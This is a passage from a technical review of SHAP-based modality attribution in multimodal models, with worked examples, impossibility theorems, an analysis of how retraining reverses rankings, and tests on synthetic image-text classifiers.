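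In *MuST*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2025) score each modality by its top feature, so the number of features matters much less than it would in a sum. They study spatial transcriptomics, which records gene activity at known positions in a slice of tissue, and they prepared 3,000 genes and 50 image components for their main model. If the SHAP values of all these features had the same spread, the maximum for the genes would typically be about 1.5 times that for the image components, while the sum of absolute values would be 60 times as large.

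A fourth rule adds up the Shapley values with their signs. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, does this for all image regions that have the same kind of shape, then lists up to three shapes with positive totals. For a modality, the signed sum is its net effect on the prediction, and one would rank modalities by the absolute value of that sum to measure influence in either direction.

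For a modality with d features, these four rules give the following scores for a single case:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j}|\phi_j|}_{\text{absolute sum}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac1d\sum_{j}|\phi_j|}_{\text{mean per feature}}\qquad \underbrace{\max_{j}|\phi_j|}_{\text{maximum}}\qquad \underbrace{\Bigl|\sum_{j}\phi_j\Bigr|}_{\text{net effect}}$$

The fifth option is to compute no feature scores at all and treat the whole modality as one player in the Shapley calculation.

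Researchers also have to choose whether to convert scores into shares before or after combining patients. Suppose there are three patients. For the first, scans score 0.8 and notes 0.2. For each of the other two, scans score 0.02 and notes 0.08. Adding up the raw scores gives scans 70% of the total. Converting each patient's scores into shares first, as Mu and colleagues do, and then averaging gives scans 40%. The results differ because adding raw scores gives more weight to patients whose predictions are far from the baseline, while averaging shares counts every patient equally.

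### One clinical feature against 768 embedding dimensions

A hypothetical model takes one clinical feature, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5, and a text embedding of 768 dimensions. The SHAP values of the embedding dimensions are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Each dimension then has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.008, roughly a sixtieth of the clinical feature's.

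| Rule | Embedding | Clinical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum | 6.13 | 0.50 |
| Mean per feature | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.034 | 0.50 |
| Net effect | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The absolute sum ranks the embedding first by a factor of twelve, while every other rule ranks it below the clinical feature. In any one patient, about half of the dimensions push the prediction up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √768, or 0.28, and an average absolute value of 0.22. Treating the embedding as one player also gives 0.22 if the two modalities are independent and the model simply adds their effects.

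With independent dimensions like these, the absolute sum is √d times the net effect, or about 28 times here. An engineer could replace the embedding with one that has four times as many dimensions, each with half the spread. The net effect would still average 0.22, but the absolute sum would double to 12.3 and the mean per feature would halve to 0.004. Both scores therefore depend partly on the number of dimensions, which need not affect the predictions.

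The example depends heavily on the dimensions' SHAP values being independent. If all 768 dimensions rose and fell together, the net effect would be 6.13, the same as the absolute sum. Even an average correlation of 0.01 between the dimensions' SHAP values would raise the net effect to 0.65, enough to overtake the clinical feature. A bar chart of mean absolute values doesn't show such a correlation, so readers can't work out a modality's net effect from published feature scores. They would need the signed values for each case.

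Estimation error can inflate the absolute sum in the same way. For an input with p tokens and patches, Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the Shapley values from 2p + 1 randomly chosen subsets, or 81 subsets when p is 40. They argue that the fluctuations average out over a whole dataset, which is true of signed errors but not of their absolute values. If all 768 dimensions were irrelevant and their estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the absolute sum would still be 6.13.

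MM-SHAP splits text and images into similar numbers of pieces, so errors of similar size would add about the same amount to both totals and pull the shares towards 50%. On VALSE, a benchmark of captions with small mistakes, the average text shares of the six models ranged only from 42% to 62%. The models might be balanced, or the narrow range might partly reflect noise. Hasić and colleagues tested MM-SHAP on two models whose driving modality was known, and it usually picked the wrong modality for one of them. Comparing models on the same inputs is probably safer than relying on the shares themselves, because the number of pieces affects the models in similar ways.

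### A whole modality as one player

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features, so that all the features in a group enter and leave together. With two modalities, this is the same calculation as in the first example of scans and notes. When each pixel is a separate player and absent pixels come from other patients, the model receives images that mix several people's scans. Treating the scan as one player avoids this, because the model then receives either the patient's own scan or another patient's complete scan.

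Jullum and colleagues prove that the signed sum of the feature values equals the group's value when the model adds up separate functions of each group and the groups are statistically independent. They accept that real data rarely meet these conditions. The sum and the group's value can still be equal when the conditions fail. For example, if the features are independent, both methods give each modality half of a two-way interaction between modalities.

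Larger interactions do make a difference. For example, a model might output the product a₁a₂b, where a₁ and a₂ belong to one modality, b belongs to another, and all three are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the features are scored separately, each gets a third of the product, so the signed sum gives the first modality two thirds and the second one third. If each modality is scored as a single player, each gets half. If the first modality had 768 features in the product, the signed sum would give it over 99.8% of the credit, even though either modality could reverse the output. Keeping the signs therefore removes one effect of size, but not all of them. Redundancy between modalities can have a similar effect if absent inputs are filled in from those present, because the modality with more copies of a shared signal gets more of the credit.

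In simulations with ten features in three or five groups, Jullum and colleagues found that the gap between the methods grew as the features became more correlated. They also found a large gap for a non-linear model with interactions between groups, even when the features were independent. That gap is unexpected because all the interactions in the model were two-way. The likely cause is sampling error, since they estimated the value of each subset from 1,000 random draws.

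Grouping also reduces computation, since putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. However, a score for "genes" does not identify which gene mattered. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* partly solves this problem for performance-based Shapley values by dividing a group's score among its features afterwards.

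### A wearable-sensor study with two rankings

*Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) reports both the absolute sum and the mean per feature for one model. The model uses data from a wrist-worn device to recognise gestures such as hair pulling and skin picking. The device has a motion sensor, five thermal sensors, and five time-of-flight sensors, which measure the distance to nearby surfaces. The data consist of 8,151 recordings of 81 people performing 18 gestures.

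Neural networks compress each sensor type's recording into a "sequence" of 1,536 numbers. Three sets of 64 numbers each represent summary statistics of the motion data, summary statistics of the thermal data, and personal details such as age and height. The final classifier receives all 4,800 numbers, and the researchers used DeepSHAP to score each one for the class that the model predicted.

| Set of features | Numbers | Absolute sum | Mean per feature |
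|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-flight sequences | 1,536 | 12.72 | 0.00828 |
| Motion sequences | 1,536 | 10.34 | 0.00673 |
| Thermal sequences | 1,536 | 1.68 | 0.00109 |
| Thermal static features | 64 | 0.79 | 0.01241 |
| Motion static features | 64 | 0.73 | 0.01135 |
| Personal details | 64 | 0.36 | 0.00569 |

Time-of-flight ranks first by absolute sum, and the thermal static features rank a distant fourth. When ranked by mean per feature, the thermal static features come first and the thermal sequences come last. If we combine each sensor's sequences with its static features, both methods rank time-of-flight first, motion second and thermal third. Thermal data then have a total of 2.47 and a mean of about 0.0015, while motion data have a total of 11.07 and a mean of 0.0069.

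The paper calls the static features the most informative per feature, but a "feature" here is one of 64 outputs of a network layer. The model expands 33 thermal statistics into 64 numbers and compresses 156 motion statistics into another 64. The thermal and motion totals are nearly equal, but dividing them by the original numbers of statistics would give 0.024 for thermal and 0.0047 for motion, a ratio of about five to one.

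The motion and thermal sequences have 1,536 numbers each, so size cannot explain the gap between their total scores of 10.34 and 1.68. Yet models trained on motion or thermal data alone were almost equally good at telling apart eight target gestures and a class for everything else. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.484 for motion and 0.470 for thermal. The time-of-flight model reached 0.614 and the full model 0.700.

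The F1 scores do not measure the sequences alone, because all three single-sensor models also received the personal details, and the motion and thermal models received their own static features. But even with the static features included, motion has more than four times the SHAP total of thermal. According to the abstract, SHAP showed that time-of-flight and motion "dominated discriminative power", but the single-sensor results give little support to this claim for motion.

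One possible explanation is that thermal and time-of-flight sensors both detect how close the hand is to the skin, so the full model may get most of the thermal information from time-of-flight. Retraining the model without thermal data would help test this. Another possible explanation is that the SHAP values for motion features cancel each other more than those for thermal features do, which the signed sums would show.

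### Whether to correct for size

The best reason to correct for group size is that an embedding's width is often arbitrary. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* lists differing group sizes among the main challenges in measuring group importance, and the 768-dimension example shows how badly an uncorrected absolute sum can mislead.

Dividing by the number of features is a poor solution, though. When the d dimensions are independent, the absolute sum is too large by a factor of √d, so dividing by d overcorrects. Dividing by √d would be right in that case but wrong if the dimensions moved together. If 100 genes each raise a patient's predicted risk score by 0.01, they raise it by 1.0 in total, but their mean is only 0.01. The mean also falls when someone adds features that the model ignores. If a single clinical feature scores 0.5, adding nine ignored fields would cut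 the clinical mean from 0.5 to 0.05 without changing the absolute sum or the net effect.

Which rule to use depends on the question. Treating a modality as one player most directly measures how much the whole modality moves the prediction, and it needs no correction for size. The net effect is a reasonable substitute when feature scores already exist and large interactions between modalities are unlikely. The mean per feature makes sense when the features are natural units with similar costs, such as blood tests, and the question is how much a typical one influences the model. The maximum shows whether a modality contains any single feature with a large influence.

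The absolute sum is the better choice when cancellation would hide a modality's influence. If one phrase in a patient's notes raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the net effect is zero, and treating the notes as one player may also give zero. The absolute sum is 0.6, which is more useful to an auditor checking whether the model uses the notes at all.

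## Theorems on Shapley rankings, and how often retraining reverses them

Every rule for scoring a modality starts from Shapley values, and these depend on what stands in for the absent inputs. There are two common choices, which Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, define as follows:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

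Here x_S contains the values of the present inputs, and S̄ is the set of absent inputs. Marginal SHAP, which most of the worked calculations used, draws the absent inputs from other cases regardless of the present ones. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match the present inputs. If a patient's notes describe severe memory loss, marginal SHAP may pair those notes with a healthy person's scan, whereas conditional SHAP would use only scans from patients with similar notes. Marginal SHAP is more common in practice because conditional distributions are hard to sample from.

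### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Suppose two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the model is f = x₁, so its output does not depend on x₂.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Value with x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| Value with x₂ only | 0 | 0.9x₂ |
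| Value with both | x₁ | x₁ |
| Shapley value of x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − 0.45x₂ |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.45x₂ |
| Mean absolute value, x₁ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute value, x₂ | 0 | 0.36 |

Conditional SHAP credits x₂, which the model ignores, and can even rank an ignored input above one that the model uses. For example, if the model were f = x₁ + 0.4w, with w independent of x₁ and x₂, w would score 0.32 and x₂ would still score 0.36.

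Crediting x₂ is correct if the question is which inputs carry information about the output, since anyone who knows x₂ can predict the output fairly well. By the definitions of Raskutti and colleagues, x₂ is irrelevant to the model's function but associated with any target that depends on x₁. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex should choose marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP could give sex a high score even if the model uses only height.

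### A zero score for the input that determines every real output

Marginal SHAP has the opposite weakness, in that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that an input whose mean absolute SHAP value is zero is not always safe to discard. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring and the model's output varies with the first input, but that input's marginal SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring.

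A smaller example can be checked by hand. Two inputs take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the model gives these outputs:

| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| x₂ = 0 | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| x₂ = −1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |

Only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, each in a quarter of cases. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 1. With neither input present, the average output is 0. With x₁ alone, the absent x₂ is 0 half the time and ±1 the other half, so the average output is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. With x₂ alone, the average is also 0. Adding x₁ therefore changes the output by −1 when it joins first and by +1 when it joins second. These changes average to a Shapley value of 0 for x₁, which leaves x₂ with a value of 1. The opposite case, x₁ = −1, works the same way, and in the remaining two cases both values are 0. The global scores are 0 for x₁ and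 0.50 for x₂.

But in every case that occurs, the output equals x₁. If the target also equals x₁, both the model and x₁ alone predict it perfectly, while x₂ alone explains none of its variance. The exact marginal ranking therefore reverses the order of predictive power. It is also a poor guide to how the model behaves on real cases, although the model does depend on x₂ for inputs that never occur. Conditional SHAP ranks the two features correctly, giving 0.50 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

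A trained model would probably not behave like this by accident. I chose the off-data outputs to make the credit cancel, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found theirs with a linear program.

But the training data doesn't rule out such behaviour, and they note that earlier researchers deliberately exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP. This breaks the links between inputs, so the average now covers every combination that marginal SHAP uses. They prove that an input's SHAP value is zero at all of these combinations if and only if the model ignores the input on all of them.

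The proof writes the SHAP value as the average value of groups of inputs after the input has joined, minus the average value of the same groups before it joined. The second average never depends on the input, so if the SHAP value is always zero, the first average cannot depend on it either. The hard step is to show that one can recover the model from the first average without bringing the input back in. This step uses the theory of Lie algebras.

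The theorems also cover scores that are small but not zero. For a model with d inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, if an input's average score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, then some function that ignores that input matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.025 for five inputs but 10 for 100 inputs, which is too large to guarantee anything. The error is also an average over shuffled data, so it could be larger on real cases. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP even if it approximates the true Shapley values badly.

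In the grid example, shuffling raises x₁'s score from 0 to 0.50, but x₂ also scores 0.50. This repair prevents someone from discarding x₁, but it doesn't rank x₁ first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't claim it does, and they add that better methods exist for discarding inputs.

### Irrelevant inputs, random guessing and shared Shapley values

Other theorems show problems with Shapley values even when the inputs are independent and the marginal and conditional versions agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, study models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They call a set of inputs an explanation of a prediction if fixing those inputs guarantees the prediction and fixing only some of them does not. An input is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no such set.

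Their example has four inputs. The output is 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four inputs are 1, the first three are enough to guarantee an output of 0. No other minimal set of inputs guarantees it, so x₄ is irrelevant. Yet x₄ has a Shapley value of 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12.

This happens because x₄ affects the expected output while any of the other inputs is unknown. If 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the others are known to be 1, the chance that exactly two of them are 1 is 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 or 0, respectively. Learning that x₄ is 1 raises the expected output from half of this chance to all of it. The increase is therefore 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 or 0, which averages 11/64, or about 0.17.

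Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of inputs from four up, there are functions in which an input irrelevant to the case being explained has the largest Shapley value. They start with a function that outputs 0 for that case, 1 for every case that differs from it in exactly one input, and 0 everywhere else. They then add the irrelevant input, a switch that must be on for the output to be 1.

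The reverse can also happen, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had

 already shown. That 2023 paper lists cases in which a relevant input gets a value of zero. In one such function, x₃ decides which of the other two inputs the model outputs: x₁ if x₃ is 0, and x₂ if x₃ is 1. When all three inputs are 1, x₃ is relevant, because x₂ and x₃ together guarantee the output. Its Shapley value is zero, because it lowers the expected output after x₁ and raises it by the same amount after x₂.

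These results concern single predictions and don't automatically apply to a global ranking. Averaged over all 16 cases of the four-input function, x₄ scores 0.19 and each of the others scores 0.09. That order is defensible, since x₄ alone explains 23% of the variance in the output and each of the others explains less than 3%. Averaged over all eight cases of the three-input function, x₃ no longer scores zero; it scores 0.125, against 0.25 for each of the other two. The theorems do show that one patient's SHAP chart is not a list of the inputs that guaranteed the prediction.

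Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result about methods that are complete (meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom) and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any such method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

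An example with one input shows how this is possible. Let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and compare f(x) = x with a zigzag that equals 3x between −1/4 and 1/4, 1 − x above that range, and −1 − x below it. Both models average zero and output 0.5 at x = 0.5, so by completeness both give x an attribution of 0.5 there. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which will happen, but could find out by running the model at x = 0.51. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task first, and say that evaluating the model repeatedly can then work better than a complex attribution method.

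The theorem shows that SHAP can fail at tasks such as predicting the effect of a small change or identifying spurious features, but not that it usually fails or that a global ranking is no better than chance.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, trace several of these negative results to linearity. A game with n players has 2ⁿ values but only n Shapley values, so many different games must share the same ones. The following invented example shows the accuracy that two sets of models gain over guessing, in percentage points:

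| Modalities present | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 10 | 5 |
| Notes | 8 | 8 |
| Blood tests | 6 | 6 |
| Scans and notes | 18 | 18 |
| Scans and blood tests | 16 | 16 |
| Notes and blood tests | 14 | 9 |
| All three | 24 | 24 |

In both games, the Shapley values are 10 for scans, 8 for notes and 6 for blood tests. Scans are the best single modality in game A and the worst in game B. Compared with game A, scans in game B add 5 points less when they come first and 5 points more when they come last, so their average contribution is the same. These Shapley values are based on performance measured against the true outcomes, so using those outcomes does not remove the ambiguity.

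Li and colleagues judge a ranking by adding the players in order and summing the value of the group after each step. The best order in game A is scans, notes, blood tests, with a total of 52. In game B that order scores 47, while putting notes before scans scores 50. They prove that for any game with at least three players, one can add a second game that leaves every Shapley value unchanged but moves the best ranking into a different class of rankings. The proof uses games whose Shapley values are all zero but that still favour some orders over others.

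They also give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible order, but the Shapley ranking of the games' sum is the worst possible order. They found the pair instantly by random search, though this doesn't show how often such cases arise in trained models.

### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

All the theorems so far concern one fixed model or one fixed game. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask instead what happens when someone trains the model again. They want a ranking to have three properties:

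- Faithful: if a model gives one input a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every trained model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This is different from completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of inputs x₁ and x₂, one model scores x₁ higher and another scores x₂ higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs first, so suppose it puts x₁ first. A stable ranking must then put x₁ first for the second model too. But a faithful ranking must put x₂ first for that model, which is a contradiction.

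The proof is only a few lines long because most of the result follows directly from its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They argue that this property follows from symmetry. If swapping two correlated inputs leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then for any model in which the first input scores higher, swapping the inputs' roles gives an equally accurate model in which the second scores higher. If the training procedure also treats both inputs alike and their scores are never exactly equal, each order appears half the time.

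Real inputs are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal average scores, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different scores changed order in only 2%. In Lending Club loan data, the three correlated pairs never changed order.

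Retraining can also reverse conditional SHAP rankings. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose retraining replaces f = x₁ with f = x₂. The marginal scores change from 0.80 and 0 to 0 and 0.80. The conditional scores change less, from 0.50 and 0.36 to 0.36 and 0.50, but the ranking still reverses. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility result extends to conditional SHAP when the two inputs have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal diagram. Their experiment on conditional SHAP is less useful because it relies on the SHAP software's "interventional" setting, which is the marginal version by Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definitions.

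### How large the effect is for boosted trees

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on x₁, it uses up most of the signal that x₁ shares with x₂, and later trees have less reason to use x₂. For two inputs with correlation ρ and T trees, Caraker and colleagues assume that the first input gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the second gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of their scores is

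$$\frac{\text{score of the first input}}{\text{score of the second input}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives about 10, even for two inputs that are equally informative. The ratios of split counts that they measured were much smaller:

| Tree depth | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
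| 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

One reason is that a single split captures only part of an input's signal. Multiplying ρ² by about 0.6 makes the formula fit the shallowest trees reasonably well, but no such correction fits trees of depth 10. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions, but the original formula is less accurate than that at high correlations. For random forests, whose trees do not depend on one another, they expect the ratio to approach 1 as the number of trees grows.

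They checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step. The formal version has 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, and while writing it they found two contradictions in their original assumptions. The core impossibility result depends on none of the axioms, only on the Rashomon property. The ratio result depends on nine, including the split counts and the proportionality between splits and importance. Only the results on averaging and on how many models a stability test requires need the full set.

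Lean can check that the ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them. In the breast-cancer models, the importance per split varied between inputs by about 35% of its mean for the shallowest trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. This variation makes the ratio less reliable but does not affect the core theorem.

### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They looked at how the models ranked pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked at least one such pair in its less common order. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

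Their introduction wrongly describes this figure as the share of datasets in which retraining changes the most important feature. The survey counts a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs as unstable even if the only pair that changes order is at the bottom of the ranking. This probably helps explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for larger ones.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate, because a test with 20 models would miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true rate is exactly 10%. But the rule can also count pairs with lower true rates. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 50 such pairs, all independent, at least one would cross it about 98% of the time.

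In the experiments on the breast-cancer dataset, 37% of the 435 pairs of inputs were unstable by the 10% rule across 50 boosted-tree models. Some of this instability came from testing each model on different patients, and with a fixed test set the figure fell to 23%. For neural networks, which most fusion models use, 87% of pairs were unstable. Sampling error in KernelSHAP explains little of that, since repeating the calculation on a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable. Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP on the boosted trees, with 91% of pairs unstable against 41% in that comparison, so measuring importance by accuracy does not avoid the problem.

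None of these experiments ranked whole modalities. If the interchangeable inputs all come from one scan, reversals among them should matter less once a researcher combines their scores into one. In simulated data with four groups of correlated inputs, pairs within a group changed order in 48% of comparisons at a correlation of 0.9, while pairs from different groups did so in less than 2%. Reversals are a greater risk when two modalities carry the same signal, because one trained model may rely mainly on the first and the next mainly on the second.

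### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model, and that the limitation comes from explaining only one model. If retraining changes the ranking, both rankings can be correct for their own models, but neither describes every model that someone might train on the same data.

Their remedy, DASH, is to train at least 25 models with different seeds, compute the mean absolute SHAP values for each, and average them. Interchangeable inputs should then get nearly equal scores, and the researcher reports a tie instead of choosing an arbitrary order. This gives up completeness to gain stability. In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals within groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

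Some pairs need many more models. For the worst perimeter and worst area in the breast-cancer data, the rate was 45% with one model, still 45% with ten, and 30% with 25. Caraker and colleagues report that it fell to zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so any two averages of 50 distinct models would have been identical. Their formula for the number of models needed to bring the rate down to 5% is

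$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is how much that difference varies between trainings. For this pair, the formula gives about 120 models. The same theory predicts a rate of about 14% with 50 models, so the reported zero is probably an artifact of the design.

Averaging can also hide what a particular model relies on. A hospital may need to know that its fusion model relies almost entirely on the notes, and an average over 24 others might not show this. Caraker and colleagues accept this limitation, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

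A stable ranking also doesn't necessarily measure predictive power. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a stable conclusion about importance can still address the wrong kind of relevance. If every model trained on the same small sample overfits the same noisy modality, averaging their SHAP scores will keep that modality at the top.

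## Experiments in which the driving input is known

The theorems show that a Shapley ranking can be wrong, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Ordinary data rarely settle the question, because nobody knows for certain which input a network relies on. Researchers therefore build a dataset in which only one input determines the correct label, train a model on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that input first.

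If only the image contains the answer, a model that is right 95% of the time must be using the image, but other inputs may also affect its predictions.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, ran an early medical test of this kind on a model that graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan. In a synthetic version of the data, they made the tumour's appearance on one scan type always match the label, and made a second scan type less reliable. They tested 16 methods that highlight image regions, including KernelSHAP and Gradient SHAP (an approximation that uses a network's gradients), and concluded that none explained the model's decisions correctly enough to meet doctors' needs.

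### An image-driven and a text-driven classifier

Hasić and colleagues ran the most direct test of modality rankings. Each input pairs an image of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing a number, drawn independently of the digit. They trained one classifier to predict the digit, which requires the image, and another to predict the number, which requires the text. Both classifiers use Gemma-3-4B, an open language model that also accepts images, followed by a small network that takes Gemma's representation of the last token as input. The digit classifier reached 95.4% accuracy and the number classifier 100%.

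They then explained 100 inputs per classifier with each method, using three random seeds. A method scored a hit when it gave the larger share of the credit to the modality that contained the answer.

| Method | Image-driven: hits | Image-driven: image share | Text-driven: hits | Text-driven: text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 45.0% | 97.0% | 64.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 63.1% | 40.0% | 48.4% |
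| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 83.9% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100% | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the model's gradient. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP. Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) is Hasić and colleagues' own method.

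KernelSHAP looks nearly perfect and MM-SHAP useless when they are tested only on the image-driven classifier, but testing only on the text-driven one suggests the opposite. Averaged over both classifiers, KernelSHAP scores 70% and MM-SHAP 63%. Both do better, but not by much, than a method that always answers "image", which would average 50% by scoring 100% on the image-driven classifier and 0% on the text-driven one.

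Averaging over cases doesn't remove the errors. MM-SHAP gives text 55% of the credit in the image-driven classifier, and KernelSHAP gives the image 52% in the text-driven one, so each method ranks the wrong modality first for one classifier. Both methods correctly give text a larger share in the text-driven classifier than in the image-driven one (65% versus 55% under MM-SHAP, and 48% versus 37% under KernelSHAP). The text share may therefore show which of two models relies more on text, even when the method ranks the wrong modality first within a model.

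The three seeds varied only the explanations. With one trained classifier per task, the study can't show whether retraining would change the hit rates.

### What separates the methods that failed

MM-SHAP and KernelSHAP score small pieces of the input, and Hasić and colleagues then combined these scores by modality. InterSHAP and CMA include or remove a whole modality at a time, and they report the interaction between modalities separately instead of dividing it between them. MM-SHAP masks the tokens and image patches it removes, whereas InterSHAP replaces a removed image or text with one from another case.

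The separate interaction term probably doesn't explain their success. In the image-driven classifier, InterSHAP assigns 91% to the image, 2% to the text and only 7% to interaction. Splitting the interaction share equally between the modalities would still leave the image far ahead.

The remaining explanations are how the input is divided into players and how missing players are masked. If the classifier ignored every text token, each token's exact Shapley value would be zero by the null-player axiom, regardless of what replaced it. So when MM-SHAP gives 55% of the credit to text, either its estimates contain errors or the classifier reacts to masked text. Both are plausible, because small estimation errors accumulate when MM-SHAP sums absolute values, and a half-masked record is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The study changed the players and the masking together, so its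 results don't show how much each contributed. Running MM-SHAP's masking with whole modalities as players would help separate the two effects.

The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because replacing the whole text does not change the output of a classifier that ignores what the text says. A method that only makes this replacement is therefore very unlikely to attribute the output to the text.

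CMA uses generative models to search for edited versions of the image and text that are close to the originals but together change the predicted class. It then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs, measures how strongly each supports the original prediction, and splits the result into contributions from the image, the text and their interaction, as in the first example of scans and notes. Unlike modality shares alone, the edits show a reader what would have changed the prediction. The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input.

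### Whether the image task needs the text

One result from the same experiment seems to contradict these findings. For the image-driven classifier, SHAPE, a performance-based method, assigned 10.0% to the image, 2.2% to the text and 87.8% to their interaction. Taken literally, these scores mean that the classifier can hardly identify a digit without the accompanying text, even though the text contains no information about the digit.

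The choice of reference probably explains this. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses accuracy as the value function. It replaces a missing modality with zeros, and when both are missing, it assumes that the model predicts the most common class. With ten equally common digits, accuracy with both missing is about 10%. If Hasić and colleagues followed the same rules, the image's 10% share corresponds to roughly nine points of accuracy, so the classifier was right about 19% of the time when it received the image and a blanked-out text.

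The image-driven classifier was right 95.4% of the time with its normal text, but the interaction was only 7% when InterSHAP replaced that text with another record's. The classifier therefore seems to need some ordinary text to work, but not the information in it. This would make sense if the last token, which the classifier uses for its prediction, belongs to the text. The same calculation gives the text-driven classifier an accuracy of at least 92% with a blank image, so it has no comparable weakness.

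The records also contain a table that assigns codes to colours, and Hasić and colleagues don't explain its role. But if the digit task depended on that table, swapping the records should have produced a large interaction too.

Wenderoth and colleagues found a similar problem with SHAPE. They trained a network on data in which one modality held all the information, and SHAPE still attributed 16.5 points of performance to cooperation between modalities. Measured with InterSHAP, the interaction was 0.2%. They attribute SHAPE's error to its masking and baseline values. SHAPE scores do sometimes agree with independent evidence. On Twitter posts, Hu and colleagues found that a text-only model did as well as the combined one, and the SHAPE scores were consistent with that result.

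A poor reference can therefore still distort a ranking when accuracy is the value function. Dividing SHAPE's interaction equally between the image and the text, as the Shapley value does, gives the image 54% and the text 46%, even though only the image matters in this task.

### How InterSHAP measures interaction

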